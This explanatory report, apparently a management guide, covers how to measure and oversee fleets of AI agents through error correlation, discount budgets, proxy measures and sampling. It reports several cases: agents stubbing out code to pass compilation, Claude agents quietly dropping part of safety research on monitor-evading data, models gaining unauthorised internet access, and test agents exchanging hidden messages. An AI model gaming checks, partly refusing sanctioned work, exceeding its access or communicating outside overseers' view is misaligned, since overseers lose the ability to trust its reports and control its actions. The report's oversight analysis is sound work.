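Correlated errors can change direction from week to week. If the renewals agents read a note that a competitor has cut its prices, they may all discount too much until someone removes the note. Another week, a different note may make them all discount too little. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each week and none between weeks, the average error over 50 weeks has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

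A shared lean is a constant error in one direction, and neither more agents nor more weeks will average it away. The expected squared error of the average is

lean² + s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

and n appears only in the second term.

Limits on single quotes are poor at detecting a lean. Suppose that, instead of applying the 15% maximum, software flags any quote with a discount below 2% or above 18%. When discounts average 10%, it flags 4.6% of quotes. If every agent then leans 2 points towards larger discounts, it flags 7.3%. At 50 quotes a week, the manager sees about four flagged quotes instead of two, an increase that could easily happen by chance. But the average discount has risen from 10% to 12%, which costs the company $1 million a year.

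The average shows the lean more clearly than the number of flagged quotes does. Over eight weeks, the agents send 400 quotes. The average of 400 independent quotes has a standard error of 4/√400, or 0.2 percentage points, so an average of 12% is ten standard errors above 10%. Over the same period, the number of flagged quotes rises from about 18 to 29, an increase of only 2.6 standard errors.

These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed and, apart from the lean, independent from one quote to the next. Normality matters most for the flagged quotes, which depend on the tails of the distribution. The average depends more on independence, and its standard error will be larger than 0.2 points if the quotes share other errors.

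### How often models make the same mistake

Several studies have measured how often models err together, mostly by giving them the same questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small models choose between a true and a false answer. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. At those correlations, ten copies of one model count as 1.4 independent agents, and ten different models count as 2.2.

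Copies of one model also bet on the answers in a simulated market. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right on 66% to 70% of the questions, no better than a single copy. Training on which of two answers people prefer appears to be one cause of the correlation. In one model with 8 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 but accuracy by only two points. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may inflate the correlations. The four models in the main comparison were also small, with only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

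More capable models also have this problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), models read the opening of a cooperative card game and had to infer which of two signalling conventions each player was using. Three copies of a model judged the same player. The table covers the players about whom the models had some evidence.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent | Equivalent independent observers |
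|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors, but its copies shared most of them. Maximum reasoning effort didn't make it more accurate on these players. The last column is based on how often all three copies fail, not on the variance of an average, so its figures aren't comparable with Begin and colleagues' 1.4 and 2.2.

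Shared errors can also help, depending on how the agents' work is combined. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a second agent checks every quote, a bad one goes out only when both agents are wrong. That happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% if they always err together. But if a renewal needs a correct price from one agent and correct terms from another, it fails when either is wrong. In that case, 36% of renewals fail if the errors are independent, but only 20% if the agents always err together.

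*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. Among 71 models that answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when the models came from different companies. These percentages are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as r in the variance formula.

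Kim and colleagues also tried a business task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. They treated a person's ratings as correct and found a typical correlation of about 0.65 between two models' errors. Some of that correlation may come from the person's ratings, because an unusual rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

Trading decisions are closer still to setting prices. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between the asset's price and its value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for one model, and averaging any number of models couldn't bring it below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models. As in the question-answering studies, more capable models behaved more alike. But an unexplained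 trade isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model may have had a good reason for it.

Whether models agree too much depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard for all of them. The cause matters to someone studying the models, but much less to the manager, because errors that coincide don't cancel out, whatever caused them.

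### How far the results apply to business decisions

In all these studies, several models or copies of a model judge the same case. But the forty renewals agents quote prices to different customers, so the measured correlations don't apply directly to the company's average discount.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities that can only be guessed roughly. They divided each error into three parts: the model's overall bias, the error it repeats on that question, and a random remainder. The random remainders were essentially uncorrelated, but the error specific to the question typically accounted for 91% of the variance. Combining the answers of 30 copies of a model therefore reduced error by only 1.7% compared with one copy, when unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least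 74%.

If forty agents price forty unrelated customers, the errors specific to each customer should largely cancel in the total, even if every agent would have made the same mistake on the same customer. A bias in one direction across all customers won't cancel, and neither will an error tied to something many customers have in common, such as a complaint on record. The latter is how the company's average reached 13%. For the company's total, a correlation of 0.68 is probably too pessimistic, but a shared bias is a serious risk. In the main experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, all 15 models erred in the same direction on average, though for five of them the bias could have been due to chance.

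The measured correlations apply more directly when several agents judge the same case, such as when one agent checks another's quote. None of the studies measured prices offered to real customers, and Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only small or medium-sized models.

The company can estimate the correlation between quotes from its own records. If single quotes have a standard deviation of 4 points and weekly averages of 50 quotes have one of 1.5 points, then the 50 quotes count as (4/1.5)², or about 7, independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.12. Some of the weekly variation may come from having different customers each week, so the manager should compare weeks with a similar customer mix.

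### A budget for the total

The most direct remedy is to limit total discounts as well as the discount on each quote. For every $1 million of contracts that the renewals agents quote on, the company allows $100,000 of discounts. Software keeps a running total and blocks any quote that would push it over the allowance. This prevents a shared lean toward larger discounts from costing $1 million a year, even if nobody finds its cause.

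The software has to reserve the money for a discount before an agent sends the quote. Suppose $10,000 is left and all forty agents look up the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for a $2,000 discount, and together they offer $80,000. The software can prevent this by deducting each discount when an agent requests it and returning the money if the customer declines.

A budget can also distribute discounts badly. In a week with 50 quotes of $20,000 each, agents that average 12% off will use up the $100,000 budget on the 42nd quote. The last eight customers get no discount, and some may be the mid-sized customers the company most wants to keep. Separate allowances for mid-sized and other customers reduce this risk, as does a reserve that only the manager can release. But a customer's discount will still depend partly on when its contract comes up. Agents can also stay within the budget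 by giving something it doesn't count, such as a free month of service.

### An alarm on the average

An alarm is gentler than a budget because it alerts the manager without blocking quotes. The average of a week's 50 independent quotes has a standard error of 0.57 points. The company could set the alarm at three standard errors above target, or 11.7%. With no lean, chance would trigger it about once in 14 years. With a lean of 2 points, it has a 70% chance of going off in the first week. An alarm on the average of two weeks' quotes, set at 11.2%, has a 98% chance of catching the same lean, which by then has cost the company about $40,000.

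Those settings fail if the agents share weekly errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the weekly average has a standard deviation of 2.86 points, and the 11.7% alarm would go off in 28% of weeks even with no lean. The manager would soon ignore it. Detecting a 2-point lean at the same three standard errors would take about 18 weeks of quotes and cost the company roughly $370,000. The company should set the alarm from the variation in its past weekly averages instead of dividing s by the square root of the number of quotes.

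One average can also hide two errors that offset each other. Suppose the agents gave mid-sized customers, who hold $30 million of the contracts, 9% off instead of 12%, and gave the other customers 11.5% instead of 7%. The discounts would still total $5 million, so the alarm would not go off even though the agents were favouring the wrong customers. An alarm for each group would catch this, but smaller groups have noisier averages, and each additional alarm increases the number of false alarms. The company therefore has to choose carefully which totals to track. When an alarm does go off, someone still has to find out what is skewing the discounts.

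### Mixing models and instructions

Running the fleet on several models reduces the correlation between agents, but less than a manager might expect. If the forty renewals agents were as correlated as Begin and colleagues measured, the correlation would be 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models.

| Models in the fleet | Average correlation | Effective number of agents |
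|---|---|---|
| One | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Two, with 20 agents each | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Four, with 10 agents each | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| Forty, with one agent each | 0.40 | 2.4 |

Using two models still leaves almost half of all pairs of agents sharing a model, and even using forty models leaves every pair with the errors that different models have in common.

Giving the agents different instructions is cheaper. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Making the copies' output more random by varying amounts reduced the correlation about as much but lowered accuracy. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that varied instructions can't remove errors common to every copy. Such instructions also suit a panel that discusses one case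 better than a fleet that has to apply one pricing policy.

Mixing models also doesn't guarantee a better result than using the best model throughout. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of their models. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than single-model teams of those five, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Mixing didn't reduce the overall bias, because the models were biased in the same direction.

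Mixing models also makes the company less consistent. Suppose one model gives an average discount of 12% and another 8%. If each handles half the quotes, they meet the 10% target together, but similar customers with $20,000 contracts pay $17,600 or $18,400 depending on which model handles them. If the first model gets three-quarters of the quotes instead, the average discount rises to 11%, which costs $500,000 a year. Each model also needs its own backbrief, so with four models the manager's 60 test answers become 240.

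A second model is more useful for checking than for quoting, because consistency matters less in checking. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three different models decided the outcomes of 1,189 real events from the same web pages. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and voting was only one percentage point more accurate than the best model alone. But on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. The company could send a person the support answers on which two models disagree. It would still miss the errors the models share, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge repeated each other's mistakes.

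Different models can also fail together because they read the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes and shared tools as examples. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues had trading agents read comments claiming that the asset's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When the agents did all the trading, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. With accurate information, the same models brought the price closer to the true value.

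If a faulty import marks every customer as having complained, all the accounting company's models will get the same false information, and nothing in the customer record will show that it is false. A checking agent that reads the original support conversations instead might catch the error.

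## Choosing measures of the combined result

A budget or an alarm helps only if the total it covers matters to the strategy, and the totals that are easiest to collect often don't. The accounting company can see at any moment how many cases its support agents have closed, but it waits up to a year to learn whether those customers stayed.

Activity is what the agents do, such as closing cases or writing code. Output is what the company delivers as a result, such as a repaired fault or a released feature. Outcome is what then changes for customers or the company.

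| Agents | Activity | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Cases closed | Problems solved | Mid-sized customers who stay |
| Renewals | Quotes sent | Contracts signed | Revenue after discounts |
| Coding | Changes merged | Features released | Features that several customers use |
| Marketing | Messages published | Enquiries from suitable companies | New mid-sized customers who stay |

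Agents' activity can rise because their work has got worse. Suppose customers have 5,000 new problems a day and each reply solves the problem five times out of six. Customers whose problems aren't solved write again, which opens another case, so the agents close 5,000 / (5/6), or 6,000, cases a day. If the agents switch to hastier replies that work only two times out of three, they will close 5,000 / (2/3), or 7,500. A manager who tracks only closed cases will see what looks like a 25% improvement.

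Activity is the easiest measure for agents to raise because it needs little besides computing power. A company that doubles its coding agents can have twice as many code changes the next day, but people usually have to review those changes and decide that they are ready before they are released. Outcomes also depend on customers, and extra agents don't give customers more time or more need for software.

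### From code written to software used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra activity reaches later stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with current developers would have been less reliable because some who appear not to use AI use it privately.

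The table adds up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
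| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to human work at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. With both set to 1 before AI, their estimates give

output = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 means extra input is a poor substitute for effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. If effort stays at 1, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the 1.51 the researchers measured. Even unlimited code would give only 1.59 times as many files (0.25^(−1/3)), and each later stage reduces the gain again. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and they fitted its two parameters to only five measured effects.

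Part of the gap may have other causes. AI tools write wordy code, which inflates the line count but not the number of releases. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they become busier. To test this, the researchers looked at Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. They gave no release estimate for agents that work alone, because they couldn't isolate those agents' contribution.

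The gap widens again when customers have to choose the product. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. The share of Apple's new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were worse or users had no more attention to give. They had barely a year of data, and their sources leave out the software that many companies write for themselves.

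In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to move people and money to the last stages of software development, such as merging and releasing. That makes sense if people are the bottleneck, but if customers don't want the software, moving them will only produce more unwanted releases.

### What a doubled target left out

A measure taken at one stage can also hide what happens at the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The researchers compared AI users with colleagues in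 the same months and attributed a smaller increase, 1.46 times, to AI.

They also checked whether developers had met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, and new features had increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. So the developers seem to have produced more, though He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

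Quality looked stable. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%. But review had changed a great deal:

| Review of pull requests | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
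| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The target recorded the increase in pull requests but not the increase in reviewers or the cost. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times.

The steady rate of undone work could mean that the code was as good as before, that reviewers noticed fewer faults, or that the faults will take longer to appear. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

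### More agents, but no more firms reporting a profit

Surveys of whole companies show a similar gap. In the 2026 survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. That share had hardly changed from 39% a year earlier in the survey by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), although large organisations were expanding their use of agents.

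Agents may be earning money despite the lack of growth. The question covered all AI, not just agents, and a company whose gain had doubled would count the same as before. Running costs, which led about one in five organisations to limit their use of AI, may also have absorbed some gains. A company without a defined process for measuring AI's effect could be making money from AI without knowing it. Respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit, and called its effect significant, were twice as likely as others to say that their organisation had such a process.

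### Two checks on the whole

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 agent workflows to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. The job covered 535,496 lines, with 64 agents working at once. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Any measure of activity would have looked excellent at that stage, even though none of the code worked.

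Sumner checked the combined result with an existing set of tests. They were written in TypeScript, a different language from those of the old and new versions, so the same tests could run on both. They contained a million assertions, each checking something the program should do. Two more agents reviewed each change, seeing only the change itself and looking for reasons it was wrong. Two days after the first full run on the company's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Within a week, every test passed on all six platforms.

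The tests showed that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases they covered. They could not show that it would crash less, which was the project's purpose. The old version had gone through the same tests on every change and still had memory leaks and crashes. The tests also could not show whether Bun's developers would find a million new lines easy to maintain.

People's use of the new version provides some further evidence. Anthropic put it into its coding tool, Claude Code, in June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model that translated it. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code in July and found signs of a Bun version that had not yet been publicly released. That supports the claim that people were using the new version, but is little evidence of how often it failed.

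Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had no such tests for its customer service. By May 2024 its AI assistant was helping with two-thirds of service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time employees, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna expected the assistant to improve the year's profit by $40 million. Fortune (2025) reports that in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began testing a new group of remote customer service staff. Siemiatkowski also promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

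Klarna kept using its assistant. GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (November 2025) reported that the assistant's workload had grown to the equivalent of 853 employees and that, by the chief executive's account, it had saved $60 million. The savings and the loss of quality may both be real, but these reports contain no figures for how far quality fell, so nobody can use them to weigh one against the other.

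Even a measure meant to warn Klarna of problems may have looked good. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees* reports a 25% drop in repeat enquiries, though it is an anonymous summary and a weak source. Customers stop writing when their problem is solved but also when they give up, so the number of repeat enquiries can't distinguish good service from bad.

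Sumner had the old program to compare with, so each test had a right answer. Customer relations have no such standard, so it is more tempting to measure them by a number such as cost.

### When a measure becomes a target

A proxy measure is a number that a company tracks because what matters is hard to measure directly. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when a government uses them to control the economy. The version of Goodhart's law that is now better known comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 discussion of British university audits that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

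This can happen without any cheating. Suppose the accounting company finds that customers whose cases closed within an hour were more likely to renew. They may have renewed because their problems were simple. If the manager tells agents to close every case within an hour, customers with difficult problems will get quick answers that don't help, and the link between speed and renewal will disappear.

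Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a strong reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. The employer may do better with a weak reward or a fixed wage, even when some tasks are easy to measure.

Suppose a human support worker gets $2 for each closed case. In an hour, the worker can close ten cases with quick replies or solve four problems properly. Quick replies earn the worker $20 and proper solutions $8. If each quick reply is worth $1 to the company and each solved problem $10, the company gets $10 from an hour of quick replies and $40 from an hour of proper solutions. On a fixed wage, a worker who takes some pride in the job may choose the proper solutions, in which case the company does better by not rewarding closed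 cases at all.

Only part of this carries over to AI agents. Because an agent earns no bonus, a number on the manager's screen doesn't affect its effort until someone writes it into the instructions. When Sumner's agents had to make all the code compile (translate into a runnable program), some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but did less. Sumner then instructed the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours. An employer whose bonus had caused the problem would probably have had to change the bonus.

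A cap on computing costs makes an agent more like Holmström and Milgrom's worker. If each support case has a fixed allowance, the more of it an agent uses to close the case quickly, the less it has left to find the cause. Developers also train models by rewarding high scores, which can create similar habits before a manager uses the model.

The manager can bring the effect back just by choosing between agents. Suppose the manager tries ten versions of the support instructions and keeps the one that closes the most cases on the first reply. That rate depends on how many problems a version solves and on how readily it closes unsolved cases. If the two vary independently across versions, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the chosen version's rate will on average be about 2.2 points above the mean. About 1.1 points of that will come from solving more problems and 1.1 from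 closing more unsolved cases, even though no agent knew about the competition.

### From the strategy statement to the measures

The manager can derive the measures from the strategy statement in four steps.

1. For each goal, find the measure closest to the outcome that the company can collect in time to act on it. If the outcome takes too long, use an output for now and keep collecting the outcome.
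2. Add a guard measure, a second number that shows whether the agents are meeting the first at the strategy's expense. To find one, ask how the first number could improve while the company became worse off.
3. Split both numbers by the groups that the strategy names.
4. Write down, before any results arrive, which result would count as failure and what the company would do about it.

For the accounting company, this could give the following table.

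| Goal | Measure | Guard measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep mid-sized customers | Share of mid-sized customers who renew | Customers who renewed but have halved their use of the software | Fewer than 89% renew over half a year |
| Hold the average discount at 10% | Discounts as a share of list price | Free months, refunds and credits | Discounts and these extras together exceed 11% over a quarter |
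| Build no features for single customers | Share of new features that at least three customers use after 90 days | Faults left unrepaired because only one customer reported them | More than one new feature in 20 has fewer than three users |
| Answer complaints by fixing the problem | Share of complaints that the customer confirms as fixed | Customers who stopped replying before the fix | Customers confirm fewer than 80% within 30 days |

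The measure for features tracks use rather than the requests recorded on the ticket form. A support agent can truthfully name three customers who asked for a feature, and two of them may never open it. The company needs the form to prevent unwanted work and the measure to check whether the form succeeds.

A guard measure works best when it tracks something that raising the main measure would put at risk. For a company that counts merged code, an obvious choice is the share of that code reviewed by a person. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no visible sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of pull requests from people running fleets of agents. The rate for those people was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding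 agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the gap.

A guard measure can become a target too. If the manager tells support agents to reduce the number of customers who stop replying, the agents may send reminders until people answer. The agents need to know that the goal is to fix the customer's problem, but they don't need the formula for the guard measure. The manager also shouldn't use the measure to choose between versions of the instructions, because it would then lose its value as an independent check.

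The company must decide in advance which results would count as failure, because almost any set of results includes some that look good. Suppose the manager tracks six measures in each of four groups, and each of the 24 numbers has a 5% probability of showing an impressive improvement by chance alone. If the numbers are independent, there is a 71% probability that at least one will show such an improvement when nothing has really changed.

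A failure line also has to allow for chance. The company's target is a 92% renewal rate among mid-sized customers. If 500 of their contracts end in half a year, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.2 points. With the failure line at 89%, a fleet whose true rate is 92% would fall below it less than 1% of the time, while one whose true rate had dropped to 86% would do so about 97% of the time. As with the discount alarm, the company should widen the margin if its past results vary more than this.

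### When the total improves and the strategy fails

Suppose 1,000 mid-sized and 1,000 small customers come up for renewal each year. Small customers have simpler needs, so the renewals agents persuade them more easily, and the results change as follows.

| Customers | Renewed last year | Renewed this year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized | 900 (90%) | 860 (86%) |
| Small | 700 (70%) | 800 (80%) |
| All | 1,600 (80%) | 1,660 (83%) |

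Total retention has risen by three points, but the company has lost 40 more of the mid-sized customers that its strategy is meant to keep. The four-point fall in their retention is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A manager who saw only the last row would probably extend whatever the agents were doing.

The overall renewal rate can also fall while every group's rate rises. Imagine that 700 mid-sized and 1,300 small customers come up for renewal next year, and that 92% of the mid-sized and 71% of the small ones renew, up from last year's 90% and 70%. Only 1,567 of the 2,000 customers renew, or 78%, because small customers, who leave more often, make up a larger share of the total. The manager should therefore look at the size of each group as well as its rate.

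Results for small groups are noisy here too, so two departures from a group of ten or twenty customers would look like a serious problem. The first groups to measure should be those in the strategy statement and any that the agents' own rules treat differently. At the accounting company, those are customers with and without a complaint on record.

### Outcomes that arrive late

To act before contracts end, the company needs an early sign that has predicted departures in the past.

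Suppose last year's records show that 200 of the 1,000 mid-sized customers halved their use of the software in the first half of their contract. Sixty of them (30%) later left, compared with 40 of the other 800 (5%). This year 300 customers have halved their use. If the same rates hold, 90 of them and 35 of the other 700 will leave, so retention will be 87.5%. The manager learns this about six months early and can ask support to contact the 300.

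The prediction depends on customers behaving as they did last year. A new mobile app might reduce the time they spend in the main program without making them less satisfied. If the company asks marketing agents to increase use, the agents may send reminders that bring customers back for a minute each week. Use would then recover even though customers still had the same reasons to leave. The company should therefore compare the prediction with actual renewals every quarter and stop relying on it when the two diverge.

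Even a reliable measure of an outcome doesn't show what caused it. Customer retention might have fallen from 90% to 86% because of the agents or because a competitor cut its prices. To separate these causes, the company needs to compare these customers with similar ones whom the agents treated differently. If retention in that comparison group fell from 90% to 87%, something other than the difference in treatment probably caused three of the four percentage points lost.

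A poorly chosen comparison group can make AI appear responsible for a difference that existed before it was adopted. In the study by He and colleagues, the developers who adopted AI early were already producing far more than their coworkers. The study therefore compared each developer's change over time with the change among those whose AI use had stayed the same. A company can get a better comparison by choosing at random. For example, it could use new renewals instructions for a random half of its mid-sized customers and keep the old ones for the rest.

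However, with 500 customers in each half, the company would have only about an even chance of detecting a four-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Two years of data would raise the chance to about four in five. A small company may never get a clear answer about a small effect, so it should reserve such tests for changes that could have a large effect.

A test of this kind also detects only the effects of differences between the groups. If the coding agents remove a bank format, customers in both groups lose it, and the comparison will show no effect. To detect damage that affects everyone, the company has to compare results with those of earlier years and ask departing customers why they left.

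## Reading the work by sample and by machine summary

The company's measures cover every customer, but they show only what someone decided to count. To learn what the agents told customers or wrote in notes to each other, somebody has to read those messages and notes. One person can read only a small share of 6,000 support cases a day, so the company has to choose that share carefully and have software read the rest.

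### A change that the scores did not show

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the dangers of its models and several failures in its own safety work. In one failure, a group of agents abandoned part of their objective while their scores stayed normal. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) gives a full account.

In a safety experiment, several Claude agents searched for training data that looks harmless to monitoring software but makes a model trained on it misbehave. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to a program that scored them. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and instead followed the work through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

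One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitors. It acknowledged that this was legitimate research, but it stopped looking for new methods, only refined existing ones, and recorded that decision in the notebook. After three days someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook, and found that several later agents had done the same.

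Anthropic treats the episode as a partial refusal of safety work. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, more than a fault in the model, because a cautious model might well decline such a task. The work was meant to produce new methods, but the scoring apparently covered the datasets and not whether the methods behind them were new.

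The case is weaker evidence for routine reading than it appears, because someone opened the notebook only after growing suspicious about the pace, and because the agents had written down what they were doing. If the agents had done less without recording it, the notebook would have been little help.

Still, shared notes are quick to read. Suppose one of the accounting company's coding agents writes a note on Monday that repairs to the bank-statement import usually fail the tests, so it is quicker to send the customer a workaround and close the ticket. By Thursday the agents have closed 22 of 25 such tickets that way. The number of closed tickets hasn't changed, and the number of repairs confirmed by customers will show the problem late because customers have 30 days to confirm. A person who spends ten minutes each morning reading new notes would see the agent's note on Tuesday.

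Agents may also share information in ways nobody planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly separate test agents had exchanged messages. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents acted on what others had posted, so a reviewer who reads only one agent's record may not find the reason for its behaviour there.

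### What a sample can show

Imagine that 0.5% of support cases breach the strategy, for example by promising a feature. That makes 30 breaches a day. If a person reads 60 of the 6,000 cases, chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one breach is

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ = 26%

On about three days in four, the reader finds nothing.

A clean sample does rule out high rates. If the true rate is p, a sample of n cases contains no breach with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

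p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a sample of 60 cases contains no breaches, the breach rate could still be as high as about 5%, so a day without findings is compatible with nearly 300 breaches. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes about 600 clean cases, or 30 hours of reading at three minutes each. The manager can read 40 randomly chosen support cases a week, so would need 15 weeks alone. A colleague who reads 60 a day would finish in ten working days.

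Pooling ten days works only if the rate is steady. A faulty instruction that ran for one day might cause 300 breaches, with none on the other nine days. The reader would find about three in the 600 cases, the same as at a steady rate of 0.5%, but could tell the two patterns apart by checking the dates of the breaches.

Three breaches in 600 cases are also consistent with a wide range of breach rates. The 95% interval is 0.1% to 1.5%, or 6 to 88 breaches a day. The sample shows that breaches occur, but a manager who changes the instructions and finds two breaches in the next 600 cases has learned almost nothing about whether the change helped.

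These calculations assume that the reader recognises every breach, but the manager caught only 45% of the seeded errors in June. At that catch rate, ruling out a breach rate of 0.5% would take about 1,330 cases instead of 600.

### Choosing which cases to read

The reader can find more breaches by sampling more of the cases where breaches are likely. Say 600 of the day's cases mention price, the contract or leaving, and 24 of the 30 breaches are in those 600. If the reader takes 45 cases from the 600 and 15 from the other 5,400, the chance of seeing at least one breach rises from 26% to 84%.

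The results of this risk-weighted sample need adjusting before anyone can use them as a rate. Two breaches among the 45 cases suggest about 27 a day, because each of those cases represents 600/45, or about 13. Without the adjustment, two breaches in the full sample of 60 would give a rate of 3.3%, or 200 a day. Each of the other 15 cases represents 360, so a single breach there would raise the estimate by 360 a day, making it far too unstable to act on. A risk-weighted sample also tends to miss breaches where nobody expects them.

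A grouped sample takes a set number of cases from each group that matters. Suppose customers who used the old bank format send 60 cases a day, 1% of the total. A random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them. If the company always includes ten of these cases, the reader will soon know how the agents treat those customers. The results need weighting before they count towards an overall rate.

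Of the 60 cases it reads each day, the company could pick 30 at random, 20 from the risky cases and 10 from small groups that the strategy affects. The random cases give an unweighted estimate of the overall rate, though collecting 600 of them now takes 20 days. They also offer some protection if the assumptions behind the other two selections are wrong.

Finding very rare events requires a search instead of a sample. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised internet access during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found four incidents. If ten of the transcripts had contained the evidence, a random sample of one million would have had only a 2% chance of including any of them.

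A search can't find anything in records it leaves out. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a separate batch. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The accounting company should count the cases in its archive each day and compare that count with the number the agents handled. If the agents handled 6,000 cases and the archive holds 5,700, a sample from the archive can't include any of the missing 300.

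### Reading everything one customer received

All these samples treat each case separately, but a customer hears from several agents. The table shows what one mid-sized customer received over three weeks.

| Date | From | Message | Checked alone |
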